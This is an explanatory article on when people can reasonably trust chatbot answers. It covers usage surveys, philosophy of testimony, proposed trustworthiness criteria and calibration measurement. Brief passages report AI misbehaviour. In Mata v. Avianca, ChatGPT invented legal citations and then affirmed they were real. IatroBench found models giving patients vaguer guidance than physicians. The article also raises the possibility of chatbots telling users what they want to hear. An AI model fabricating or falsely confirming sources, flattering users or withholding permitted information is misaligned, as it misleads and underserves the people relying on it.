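# Trusting AI chatbots: reasons, sources, checkable reasoning and the effect of an authoritative tone

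## What it means to trust a chatbot's answer

A chatbot is a computer program that replies to questions in ordinary language. The best known, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude, run on large language models, which generate text by predicting it piece by piece. People now ask chatbots things they used to ask search engines, colleagues or doctors, and they usually get a finished answer in good prose, with or without links to documents. They then have to decide whether to believe it. They may believe it because it comes with good reasons, because the system has a good record, or only because it sounds confident, and these are not equally good grounds for belief. The study of trust in chatbots draws on the work of philosophers, who have long asked when it is reasonable to take someone's word, and of researchers in human-computer interaction, who run experiments on what leads users to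 accept an answer.

Chatbot use has spread quickly. In February 2026, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. The detailed results show that 49% use chatbots and 24% use one daily (Pew Research Center, 2026). In August 2024, 33% had ever used one, though the wording of the question has changed since then. In the 2026 survey, 42% of adults, or 86% of chatbot users, use them to search for information, the most common use. A fifth of adults ask for medical advice. When Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) asked about eight specific health reasons in June, for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 34% of adults named at least one. That difference is probably due more to the longer list than to four months of growth. Some 22% use chatbots to learn about treatments, and 15% to help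 decide whether to see a doctor.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. For a question *q* and a reply made of tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

P(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ | *q*) = P(*w*₁ | *q*) × P(*w*₂ | *q*, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *q*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)

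Each factor is the probability of a token given the text before it, and none of them tests whether a statement is true. Chatbots are right far more often than chance because of their training. Developers first fit the probabilities to an enormous body of writing, much of it accurate, and then adjust them to favor replies that score well with human raters or automatic checks. Many chatbots also search the web and add what they find to the text the model continues from, or generate lengthy working before the final reply. Both can improve accuracy, but the model still generates the final reply one token at a time.

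An assured tone is much weaker evidence of accuracy in a language model than in a person. A pharmacist who has forgotten a dose will tend to hesitate, and one who bluffs risks a reputation, so a pharmacist's confidence carries at least some information. A model writing about a medicine can follow the words "typically starts at" with a right or a wrong number in the same grammar and calm professional register, and the wrong number takes no extra computation. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) notes that fluency does not guarantee factuality. Errors may still leave traces inside the model, but the reader normally sees only the finished sentence. For example, the probabilities may spread over several candidate numbers where a mistake is likely, and researchers can measure how well such signals match accuracy.

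### Two examples

Warren and colleagues wrote pairs of chatbot replies, one correct and one incorrect, to test how labels and sources affect users. A reader can do much more about the error in one of these pairs than in another.

The first is a school physics problem. A force of 4 newtons pushes a 2 kg block across a frictionless surface, and the user asks for its acceleration. The correct reply cites Newton's second law, F = ma, rearranges it to a = F/m and gets 2 m/s². The incorrect reply has the same layout but misstates the law as acceleration equals mass times force, so it multiplies 4 by 2 and gets 8. A reader who remembers the law can spot the mistake. One who has half forgotten it can still work out that, under the incorrect formula, the same push would speed up a heavy block more than a light one, which anyone who has pushed a loaded trolley knows to be false.

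In the second example, a user asks for the recommended oral dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. In the reply that Warren and colleagues mark as correct, treatment typically starts at 100 mg twice daily, with a usual maintenance dose of 200 to 400 mg twice daily and up to 1,200 to 2,400 mg a day for some patients. In the incorrect reply, the starting dose is 500 mg twice daily, and the later figures are also higher. The rest of the wording is identical, including the closing advice to consult a healthcare professional. Both sets of doses are also internally consistent, with the starting dose lowest and the maximum highest. A lay reader couldn't tell from the replies alone which was wrong, but could quickly find out from the drug's official leaflet.

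The wrong replies were invented for the experiment, so they are not evidence of how often current chatbots make such mistakes. They illustrate the difference between errors a reader can find in the text and errors a reader can find only by checking something outside it.

### Trust and reliance

To trust an answer, or the system that produced it, is to expect it to be right without being able to be sure. This attitude differs from reliance, which is the behaviour of using the answer, whatever one thinks of it. People usually rely on what they trust and avoid what they doubt. Among Americans who do not use chatbots, 45% told Pew Research Center that doubts about accuracy were a major reason.

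Trust and reliance can also occur separately. Someone may fully expect the 100 mg figure to be right and still ask a pharmacist, because a mistake would be serious. Reliance without much trust seems to be common. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reported on a separate Pew poll in which more than 20% of respondents at least sometimes took health questions to chatbots, but only 18% rated the chatbots extremely or very accurate. Nearly half called them very convenient. Whether people find chatbots helpful may therefore reveal little about whether they expect the answers to be true. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 95% of those who use chatbots for health consider the information at least somewhat helpful, but a person can find a quick, easy answer helpful and still plan to confirm it elsewhere.

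Reliance also comes in degrees. A doctor may weigh a chatbot's suggestion against her own view. If she defers to the chatbot, substituting its judgement for her own, she removes one of the chances to catch a mistake.

Since an answer may be right or wrong, and the reader may use it or not, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The reader uses it** | Appropriate reliance: accepts 100 mg as the starting dose | Overreliance: accepts 500 mg as the starting dose |
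| **The reader does not use it** | Underreliance: dismisses the 100 mg figure | Appropriate rejection: dismisses the 500 mg figure |

Warren and colleagues use "overreliance" to mean erroneously trusting or following AI advice, so the term covers both attitude and behaviour. Using it only for behaviour has the advantage that an observer can count cases.

Overreliance and underreliance should be measured together. If a chatbot gives 100 answers and 90 are right, a user who accepts everything overrelies 10 times and never underrelies, while a user who rejects everything underrelies 90 times and never overrelies. Neither has shown any skill at telling right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, a design that lowers overreliance may only have made users more suspicious of every answer. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's output reduced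 overreliance but also made people more likely to reject correct answers. How bad each error is depends on the question. Dismissing the correct labetalol dose may only lead to a phone call to a pharmacist, while accepting the wrong one means starting on five times the proper amount.

### What trust can rest on

The table records outcomes but not how the reader reached them. Two people might both accept the 100 mg figure, one because she has looked it up in the leaflet and the other because the reply reads like something a doctor would write. Both belong in the same cell. If the reply gave the figure as 500 mg and was otherwise unchanged, the first person would catch the error, but the second would accept 500 mg as readily as 100 mg.

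Only the first person's trust is warranted, meaning that it is based on something that tracks whether the answer is true. The second person's trust turned out well by luck. Warranted trust can still lead to error. Someone who relies on a system that is right 99 times in 100 will overrely about once in every hundred answers, and may have been reasonable each time. A single good or bad outcome is therefore poor evidence of whether trust was warranted.

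A user can have several grounds for believing a chatbot. One is its record, meaning how often it has been right on questions of the same kind. A record is useful even when the reader cannot judge the answer at all, as with labetalol, but a long run of correct physics homework is little help in judging answers about drug doses. Personal experience is also an unreliable way to compile a record, because people can report only the errors they noticed. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 81% reported coming across inaccurate answers in the previous 30 days, but that figure would not reflect a wrong dose that nobody looked up.

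Another ground for trusting an answer is a source, a document that a reader can open to check the claim. The labetalol case requires one. A source justifies trust only if it exists and supports the claim, but links can impress readers who never follow them. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, one of whom felt that a link made it seem as if the system had done research. The same person had previously followed chatbot links to websites that did not exist.

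A reader may also judge an answer by its reasoning. An explanation is a set of reasons given to the user to support an answer, and a reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model writes before or alongside it. In the block problem, the displayed working is enough because the reader can check each step. With the drug, there is no working to check, since nobody derives a dose from principles that a lay reader knows. An explanation or trace may also be unfaithful, meaning that it does not describe what produced the answer. This does not matter in the block problem, because sound working supports the answer 2 however the model reached it.

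The remaining possible ground for trust is an answer's manner, meaning its fluency, friendliness, professional register and expressed confidence. Expressed confidence is how sure an answer sounds or claims to be, in words or numbers, and a hedge such as "it may be" lowers it. The two labetalol replies have the same manner, so it cannot help anyone choose between them. Manner could in principle become a good ground for trust. If tests showed that answers marked "85% confident" were right about 85% of the time, the system would be well calibrated at that level, and its track record would support the label. Without such tests, the label is only part of how the answer sounds.

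Users do not always draw the distinction. One interviewee took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked its answer, so she would not need to. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 participants asked a chatbot a health question and received false information. Participants found the information more credible when the chatbot was highly conversational.

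### How often users say they check

Most figures on how often people check chatbot answers are self-reported, and they vary widely with the question asked. In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people who used a chatbot at least monthly and asked how often they took each of seven steps to verify an answer, from looking up more information online to talking the topic over with a friend. Of these, 39 never verified answers and 14 always did, leaving 94.7% somewhere in between. That group presumably includes both people who occasionally mention an answer to a friend and people who open nearly every link.

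A survey by F-Secure (2026), which sells online protection, used cruder categories and got a more discouraging result. About 30% of respondents regularly check chatbot answers, 35% do so only sometimes, and 35.5% rarely or never do. Yet nearly nine in ten said that checking was fully or mostly their own responsibility. The company has some interest in such a result, but a gap between what people think they should do and what they do is hardly surprising, since checking an answer takes more effort than accepting it.

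The 2026 edition of the Digital News Report, an annual international survey, found that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original sources, according to Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists. The share was 56% in South Korea and 26% in Denmark. People don't always click to check an answer. The Decoder, covering the same survey, puts the share of chatbot users who click to verify facts at 44%. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that, among people who had seen the AI-written answers above search results, a third said they always or often follow the links and 37% said they sometimes do.

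Evidence of how people actually behave is harder to find. In the experiment that McVerry describes, some participants could use a verification option built into the chatbot, and nearly half of them did. One of the false claims in the experiment was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

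## Deciding whether an answer can be believed without reasons

A reader who accepts a chatbot's figure of 100 mg for labetalol doesn't know why it is 100 and not 500. Patients also accept doses from doctors without knowing the reasons for them, and few people would call them irrational. These patients usually have some reason to trust the doctor.

A clinical trial that found 100 mg twice daily safe and effective would be a reason to believe the answer itself. A pharmacist's licence supports the answer only indirectly, by giving us a reason to trust the pharmacist, and it would have supported 500 mg equally well if she had named that dose instead. Someone who has only this indirect support needs it to be strong, because they can't tell from the dose alone whether the source is wrong.

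In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes up this problem for a novice who must choose between two supposed experts who disagree. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or too little confidence in them to use them. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later paper, calls it extremely unpromising for the novice to try to settle the question herself, since training gives experts a significant edge, which leaves her to judge the source instead.

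### Whether a hearer needs grounds for trust

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* that we trust witnesses because, in our experience, the facts usually match their reports. He thought we should weigh that experience against how unlikely the reported event is, and believe in a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. This test works on gross errors. Anyone familiar with tablets would reject a chatbot's answer that the dose of labetalol is 50,000 mg. But an answer of 500 mg would seem plausible even if it were wrong, because many familiar painkillers come in that strength.

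Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, defends a modern view of this kind. She argues against the idea that a hearer may assume, without investigating, that a speaker is trustworthy unless the hearer knows of strong evidence to the contrary. Fricker thinks that anyone who speaks a language knows too much about lies and honest mistakes to form beliefs this way. If a significant share of assertions are false, it is not rational to believe something just because someone asserted it.

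Fricker asks only that a hearer keep monitoring the speaker for signs of untrustworthiness. This monitoring is often unconscious, and the hearer can take sincerity as the default while she does it, so she need not vet every stranger who tells her the time. She needs evidence only about this speaker on this occasion and doesn't have to show that testimony in general is reliable. Fricker concedes that showing this is probably hopeless, because children acquire their language and their picture of the world through simple trust.

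Others start from trust. According to Goldman, Tyler Burge holds that we are entitled to accept what people present to us as true if we understand it and have no stronger reasons against it. Burge does not derive this entitlement from experience. Richard Foley similarly thinks it reasonable to let other people's opinions influence us even when we have no special information about their reliability. Part of the motivation is that requiring evidence of reliability first looks unworkable, because nobody has personally checked enough of what they have been told to build a case for believing people in general.

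Goldman is not entirely convinced. A young child hears people talk about the furry cat or the toy under the piano, and can see that they are looking at it. This early experience may give her good evidence that people mostly talk about things they are in a position to know. If our trust in speech comes from such experience, it transfers badly to chatbots, which compose descriptions from other descriptions and have never seen the things they describe.

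The two labetalol replies show the limits of a default entitlement to believe. Under Burge's principle, a reader who sees only the 500 mg version may accept it unless she has stronger reasons not to. Fricker distinguishes strong evidence that a speaker is untrustworthy from circumstances that merely raise the question, and the general knowledge that chatbots make mistakes seems to be one of those circumstances. If it is enough to cancel the entitlement, the default will almost never apply to chatbots; otherwise, the default permits her to believe the 500 mg figure. If she sees both replies, the principle supports each equally and cannot help her choose.

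The dispute over defaults may matter less than what the hearer learns about the source. In one of Goldman's examples, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and color of passing cars. You may well be justified in believing him. But if you open your eyes and see that he is blindfolded and facing away from the road, you lose that justification, whatever its basis. Learning that a chatbot wrote a dose of labetalol without opening any document weakens your justification in a similar way, but less severely, because a model trained on many accurate pages about the drug has some means of getting the dose right, while the man has no means of identifying the cars.

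Fricker's proposal has an empirical weakness of its own. Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, argues from research on deception detection that monitoring speakers is no more reliable than trusting them blindly. The research suggests that people are mostly wrong to believe they can spot a liar. The two labetalol replies are identical in manner, so a reader has nothing to monitor. Michaelian's evidence concerns deception, though, and gives no reason to think that facts about a source's competence, such as a published error rate, are equally useless.

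### Hardwig's argument applied to a machine

John Hardwig, whose papers of 1985 and 1991 Goldman discusses, described a layperson's reliance on an expert as blind. The layperson usually lacks the premises from which the expert reasons, cannot judge how well they support the conclusion, and does not know the objections. Hardwig still thought laypeople could gain knowledge this way, and he did not conclude that they should stop relying on experts. It is hard to see how anyone could manage otherwise. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) start from the same dependence in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, noting that no one has the time, mental capacity or means to master every subject.

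Goldman objects to the word "blind". A novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have her own reasons to think that the expert has good ones. A patient who knows nothing about blood pressure may know that her doctor trained for years, gets referrals from other doctors, and could be struck off by a regulator.

Half of Hardwig's argument also applies to chatbots. A lay reader cannot assess the pharmacology behind a dose, whoever supplies it, so it would be unfair to require this of her only when the supplier is a machine. The other half assumes that somebody has the reasons. With a doctor this is nearly always true, even if the doctor merely remembers the figure and the reasons lie with the researchers and regulators who set it. When a chatbot gives 100 mg as the starting dose of labetalol, that figure may also come, through its training data, from people who had reasons.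 But a language model can still generate 500 mg, a starting dose nobody ever had a reason for. The reader therefore needs grounds to believe both that someone worked the answer out properly and that it reached her unchanged.

Institutions supply many of the grounds for believing a human expert's answer without reasons. Marchal and colleagues list peer review, professional incentives for truthfulness and penalties for intellectual dishonesty. A chatbot's developer also has a reputation to protect, but this gives weaker support to any single answer. A pharmacist can lose her licence over a badly wrong dose, whereas a chatbot has no licence and its developer may never find out about the error.

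### Reliability without access to reasons

Perhaps the reader does not need to be able to state her grounds for believing an answer. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman developed it in earlier work, using perception, memory and good reasoning as examples. Internalists reply that the believer must also have access to the reasons that support her belief. For example, if someone reads the temperature off a working thermometer, a reliabilist can count her belief as justified even if she has no idea how the thermometer works. An internalist will ask what reason she has to think it is accurate.

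On the reliabilist view, a lay reader could be justified in believing a chatbot's answer about a dose without sources, an explanation or any understanding, provided the chatbot was reliable enough. But its reliability depends on the group of questions used to measure it. A chatbot might get 95% of all health questions right, 99% of questions about the usual dose of a common drug and 80% of questions about combining several medicines. It is unclear whether the 95% or the 99% should apply to the labetalol answer, or whether the 80% applies instead if the reader mentions that she also takes two other drugs. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It affects human sources too, but people have a rough sense of where a doctor's competence ends, and a chatbot's may end somewhere they would not expect.

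Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that language models approximate the reliabilist standard but fail the internalist one. They pass on information that people have already worked out, but cannot justify it because they have no access to the reasons it is well founded. Hila holds that only justification through reasons produces knowledge in the full sense. On this view, understanding the proof is the highest justification for believing a mathematical theorem, and taking the theorem from a reliable source is a weaker one.

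A patient who accepts a dose is not at fault on this view, because Hila accepts that people have limited time and ability and must take most of their beliefs from others. A commuter who drives across a bridge relies on structural engineers, who rely in turn on standards that they could examine and revise if the evidence changed. Justification comes from this whole arrangement, in which the commuter's part is to keep evaluating whether her sources are reliable. Hila worries that the engineers will also begin to take correct results from a machine without understanding them, so that fewer and fewer people can tell when a standard is wrong. By this reasoning, a patient's reliance on a chatbot for a dose is much less troubling than a pharmacologist's.

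Whether chatbots are reliable transmitters, as Hila describes them, depends on the system and the question. Hila also notes that models produce plausible falsehoods, often called hallucinations, and that some researchers think these can never be wholly eliminated. A reader who wants to believe an answer because the chatbot is reliable has to find out how often it is right on similar questions, which philosophical argument cannot establish.

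### Whether a chatbot can testify

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* defines testimony as the assertion of a declarative sentence by a speaker to a hearer or an audience. A chatbot's reply contains declarative sentences, but it is less clear whether anyone asserts them.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, deny that language models form beliefs or qualify as epistemic agents. They do not regard a hallucination as a malfunction, because choosing tokens by probability does not separate true continuations from false ones. They coin the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, and users feel that they know something without having judged it.

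Concluding that chatbots cannot deserve trust would be a further step. Fricker defines a speaker as trustworthy with respect to an utterance if the utterance is sincere, meaning that she believes what she asserts, and she is competent, so that if she sincerely asserted the claim on that occasion, it would be true. If a chatbot has no beliefs, it can never be sincere and therefore can never be trustworthy in this sense.

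But the definition includes sincerity because people can know the truth and say something else. Without sincerity, it requires only that if the system were to give this answer to this question, the answer would be true. A machine can meet that condition, as a thermometer does within its range. Even if a chatbot has no beliefs, its answers might still be deliberately misleading, since a developer can shape them to serve some end other than truth.

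People sometimes mean more by trust than expecting an answer to be right. Marchal and colleagues note that philosophers have given trustworthiness a moral side, so that those who invite others to depend on them ought to be honest and conscientious. If trust means relying on someone's conscience, people cannot trust a system without one, but they can still expect its answers to be right. Marchal and colleagues take the functionalist view that a system that reliably behaves truthfully and acknowledges its limits does the same job as a person with those virtues, whatever its internal states. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, likewise adopt an "instrumental stance" and ask whether outputs function as if the system recognised its limits, without claiming that it knows or believes anything.

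Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a stronger argument about how chatbots come to be right. They hold that an output is grounded only when the learned probabilities happen to coincide with the facts, or when something outside the model constrains it. The word "happen" understates the effect of training, because when thousands of accurate documents agree on a dose, the match between the probabilities and the facts is not accidental. Still, their description helps to predict that the match will fail on questions that the training text covers thinly or inconsistently.

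Fricker thinks the best way to judge a speaker is to explain why the speaker made the assertion. If a reliable friend claims to have seen a flying saucer, we consider whether she is joking, has been tricked or has really seen one, and believe her only if the last explanation is the best. If a chatbot gives the standard dose of a common drug, the best explanation may be that the figure recurs in many accurate texts. If it gives a dose for an obscure combination of drugs, the best explanation may be that a number of roughly that size suits the sentence. Lay readers can make only crude guesses about this, but even a crude guess is a better guide than tone to which answers can be believed.

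### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. The definition could fit a chatbot in some fields if "beliefs" were replaced with "answers". He lists five kinds of evidence that might help a novice decide which of two supposed experts to believe: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. A chatbot user can get some of this evidence fairly easily.

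A novice who can judge an argument's premises and see that they support its conclusion is directly justified in believing the conclusion, as with the force and acceleration problem. But most expert arguments contain what Goldman calls esoteric premises, which outsiders cannot assess. A novice may then learn something indirectly from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, that is an inconclusive sign that the first has greater expertise. Goldman treats quick, smooth replies as a much less reliable sign, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them without knowing the subject.

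A chatbot user could stage such a debate by pasting one system's answer into another and asking for objections. But a language model can write a fluent rebuttal of a correct claim on request, so a rebuttal alone is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. It becomes useful when it mentions something the user can look up.

Agreement is easier to get and easier to overrate. Suppose that two chatbots both give 100 mg. Let *H* be the claim that this is the correct starting dose, and let *X* and *Y* stand for the first and second chatbot giving that figure. Goldman's analysis, transferred to this case, compares how probable the joint answer is if *H* is true with how probable it is if *H* is false:

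P(*X*, *Y* | *H*) / P(*X*, *Y* | not *H*) = [P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X*, *H*) / P(*Y* | *X*, not *H*)]

The second chatbot's agreement affects the strength of the evidence only through the last factor. If *Y* is just as likely to repeat *X*'s answer when the answer is false as when it is true, this factor equals 1 and the agreement adds nothing, however often *Y* agrees with *X*. Goldman gives the example of a guru with slavish followers, where a thousand followers provide no more evidence than the guru alone.

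Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that 100 mg is correct, and *X* gives that figure 90% of the time if it is correct and 10% of the time if it is not. Once *X* answers 100 mg, the probability that the figure is correct is 90%. The same answer from a second chatbot with the same accuracy and fully independent errors would raise it to almost 99%. If the second chatbot agreed with the first 95% of the time when the first was right and 60% of the time when it was wrong, the same answer would raise the probability only to about 93%.

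Chatbots from different companies are unlikely to be fully independent. Marchal and colleagues warn that systems trained on overlapping data and optimised for similar objectives may come to behave alike. A second opinion from another chatbot is therefore useful, but probably less so than it seems. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure can be useless. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a case that Karnatak and colleagues analyse, two American lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When others questioned the citations, one of them asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were. The court sanctioned the lawyers and their firm.

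Degrees, licences and ratings give a novice other people's appraisals of an expert. Goldman treats these as a kind of agreement too, since an institution certifies people who have mastered the methods and facts it considers fundamental. The nearest equivalents for chatbots are benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, some of which cover medicine or law. A high score is evidence of expertise, but it establishes less than a qualification does. Karnatak and colleagues point to MetaMedQA, a benchmark that tests whether models can detect when the correct answer is missing from the options. Models with high accuracy on standard medical tests did not necessarily have this ability. We expect a qualified pharmacist to know when she needs to look up a dose, but an ordinary exam score does not show whether a model can do the same.

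Interests and biases are often the easiest thing for an outsider to find out. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A chatbot user can usually learn who develops the system and how the company makes money. She can infer that the company would like her to keep using it, but not much about whether to trust a starting dose, since the company gains nothing obvious from a higher one. Goldman worries more about biases that run through an entire field, because the other experts a novice might consult share them. If the usual training methods inclined most chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, comparing chatbots would not reveal it.

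Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence, but this raises the question of how someone who knows nothing about a field can tell whether an expert's past answers were right. His solution is that a statement only experts can judge from one position may be open to anyone from another. In 2000, only an expert could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have some special knowledge or method, and outsiders can recognise this without sharing it.

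The chatbot user has an advantage here, because she does not have to wait until 2130 to check an answer. She can check a dose that she could not have worked out herself by reading the leaflet. She could also look up the doses of 20 common drugs and compare them with the chatbot's answers. She would learn more from this than from months of casual use, but a perfect score would not prove much, because a system that was wrong one time in ten would still get all 20 right about 12% of the time. Measuring accuracy properly takes far more questions than one person is likely to check.

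### Conditions proposed in 2026

Every item on Goldman's list is something the novice has to look for. Two 2026 proposals shift much of that burden to the system and its builders. Both set out norms without testing them on users.

Karnatak and colleagues ask when a particular user has adequate grounds to rely on a particular output, verify it, contest it or leave it alone. They assume that the system is accurate and add three conditions they consider necessary. Epistemic humility means that the system shows the limits of its competence in a way the user can act on, and keeps doing so when the user asks for confirmation. Epistemic access means that users can inspect the evidence for a claim and challenge it. Resistance to epistemic injustice means that the system takes users seriously as people with knowledge of their own.

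Both labetalol replies fail at least the demand for access, as they offer no evidence to inspect. Their closing advice to consult a professional does not count as humility, since Karnatak and colleagues expressly exclude generic disclaimers. A humble reply would have to tell the reader what specifically was uncertain and where to check it. Users can misread even a good signal. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA-AI, a question-answering system used by over 2,200 professionals. When it had only about 50 reports to draw on, it declined to answer between 40% and 70% of the time, and users took this to mean it was not very capable. After the collection grew to more than 4,000 World Bank reports, the refusal rate fell below 10%, and users could read a refusal as a judgement about the evidence.

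For the condition about injustice, they draw on IatroBench, a set of clinical scenarios. In 22 of these, researchers gave models the same case as a question from either a patient or a physician. Across five models, the physician's version drew more complete guidance. In one example, a psychiatrist received detailed instructions for safely reducing a dose of medication, while a patient with the same problem got a generic referral. A patient asking about labetalol may therefore get less information than the model could have given, with no sign that anything is missing.

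The three conditions may not all be necessary. A system could be unfair to some users but still give this reader the correct dose, with a clear statement of its limits and a link to the official leaflet, which she reads. Her belief would seem warranted. Karnatak and colleagues argue that dropping any condition would let in systems with a distinct epistemic defect. They may be right, but a defect in a system does not always undermine every belief someone forms by using it. The argument that humility and access help a particular reader is much stronger.

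They also distinguish between deferring to an answer because it is easiest, because reliable signals justify it, and because misleading signals seem to justify it. They regard the last kind as especially damaging because it can mislead even careful users. For example, an untested confidence label could mislead a reader however closely she attended to it.

Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, propose judging a system by its competence, falsifiability and virtuous behaviour. The system should demonstrate competence in each field separately and meet agreed thresholds before it goes into wide use. To be falsifiable, it should make claims in a form that lets others show them to be wrong. It should be able to report what evidence it used, how it weighed conflicting evidence, and under what conditions its conclusion would no longer hold. The virtues include truthfulness and a readiness to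 revise. For labetalol, a falsifiable answer might name the document, its date and the patients the dose applies to, so that a reader could check them.

Marchal and colleagues admit that current systems fall short. The reasoning these systems display may not reflect how they reached their answers, and long explanations can tire users or give them misplaced confidence. The researchers also think no property of a model will be enough by itself. Human experts earn trust partly through the institutions around them, and the researchers want comparable arrangements for AI, including public records of corrections and reference collections vetted by humans.

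### What each position demands in practice

For a reader with a prescription in her hand and a chatbot's dose on the screen, the positions lead to different amounts of work.

| Position | Before using the dose |
|---|---|
| Hume: belief rests on experience | Ask how often such answers have proved right, and whether the figure is plausible |
| Fricker: assess the speaker each time | Find some evidence that this chatbot is competent on drug doses |
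| Burge and Foley: trust by default | Nothing, unless there is a reason for doubt, such as a conflicting figure |
| Reliabilism: a reliable process suffices | Use a system that is in fact highly accurate on such questions, even if she cannot show it |
| Hila: reasons, or sources whose reliability one keeps evaluating | Check the system's reliability from time to time; seek full understanding if the subject is her profession |
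| Goldman: evidence about the expert | Look for a track record, independent test results and independent agreement |
| Karnatak and colleagues: humility, access and recognition | Prefer a system that flags specific limits and lets her inspect and contest its evidence |
| Marchal and colleagues: competence, falsifiability and virtue | Prefer a system with proven competence in medicine and claims that she could show to be wrong |

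With labetalol, most of these differences are unimportant because the reader can check the leaflet. The leaflet is also testimony, but it comes from identifiable people who had reasons for the figure and answer to a regulator. The positions lead to different conclusions when no such document exists, as when the reader asks whether labetalol is suitable for her, given two other medicines and a heart condition. A default entitlement would let her believe the answer until some doubt arose. Someone who follows Fricker or Goldman would want results showing how well the system answers questions that complex, which the reader is unlikely to find. A reliabilist could tell her only that she is justified if the system happens to be good at such questions. She would do better to ask a pharmacist, who can look at her records and is accountable for the advice.

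## Measuring whether a chatbot's confidence matches its accuracy

The reader who wonders whether she can take labetalol with two other medicines needs to know the chatbot's track record, which she cannot compile herself. A success rate alone would only partly help. If the chatbot gets nine questions in ten right but sounds equally sure every time, she learns that a tenth of its answers are wrong but not which ones to check with a pharmacist. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that two models with 90% accuracy are not interchangeable if only one assigns lower confidence to its wrong answers.

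A full test therefore records the chatbot's confidence in each answer and whether the answer was right. A tester can then measure calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy, and discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Collecting questions, grades and confidence scores

The test questions should resemble the ones people ask. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, chose Natural Questions, a collection of real user queries, partly for this reason. Many other tests use deliberately obscure questions. One item in SimpleQA, a widely used set of short factual questions, is how old Ken Noda was when the Reagans invited him to perform at the White House. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*,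 report that GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, answers about 20% of SimpleQA questions correctly but nearly 60% of those in NQ-Open, a set built from Natural Questions. Neither figure is the model's accuracy in general. Someone compiling a record for the labetalol reader would collect questions patients ask about medicines, including awkward ones about combinations, and keep them private so they could not end up in a later model's training text.

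Grading is easy when a question has one short answer. A tester can compare a dose with the official leaflet, run a piece of code or check the result of a calculation. But a long reply about labetalol might contain nine correct statements and one dangerous one, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider scoring such open-ended answers an unsolved problem. Some benchmarks use another language model as the grader, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that it may mark a bluff as correct. Sometimes the question is ambiguous. "What is the usual dose?" may have different right answers for different patients, so doubt about it need not reflect a gap in the model's knowledge.

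The tester also has to decide how to treat refusals. Leaving them out makes a model that declines every hard question look better than it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used four-option questions and scored each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence. Tao and colleagues left refusals out when they measured calibration but counted them as zero confidence when they measured discrimination, because declining to answer is itself a way of separating questions a model can answer correctly from those it can't.

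Confidence is harder to measure than correctness. One option is to use the model's token probabilities. Their product, *p*, shrinks as replies get longer, so researchers often take its *T*th root, *p*^(1/*T*), where *T* is the number of tokens. This score measures how likely the wording was, which can differ from how likely the claim is, because equivalent phrasings such as "100 mg twice daily" and "one 100 mg tablet morning and evening" split the probability between them. Most companies that sell access to their models also don't disclose token probabilities.

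A simpler method is to ask the chatbot for a number, for example by adding "give your confidence from 0 to 100" to each question. This works with any chatbot, but the result depends on how the tester phrases the request, and few users ask for a number.

Users mostly see confidence expressed in words such as "probably", which a tester must turn into numbers. Tao and colleagues had language models write answers with varying degrees of doubt, then paid online workers to rate how confident 10,000 of the answers sounded. After discarding careless ratings, they trained a small model to predict a sentence's average rating. Its typical error was about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 13 or 14 for GPT-5, the best of the large models they tried. An average hides real disagreement, though. Tao and colleagues accept that one person could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to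 mean 30% and another 70%.

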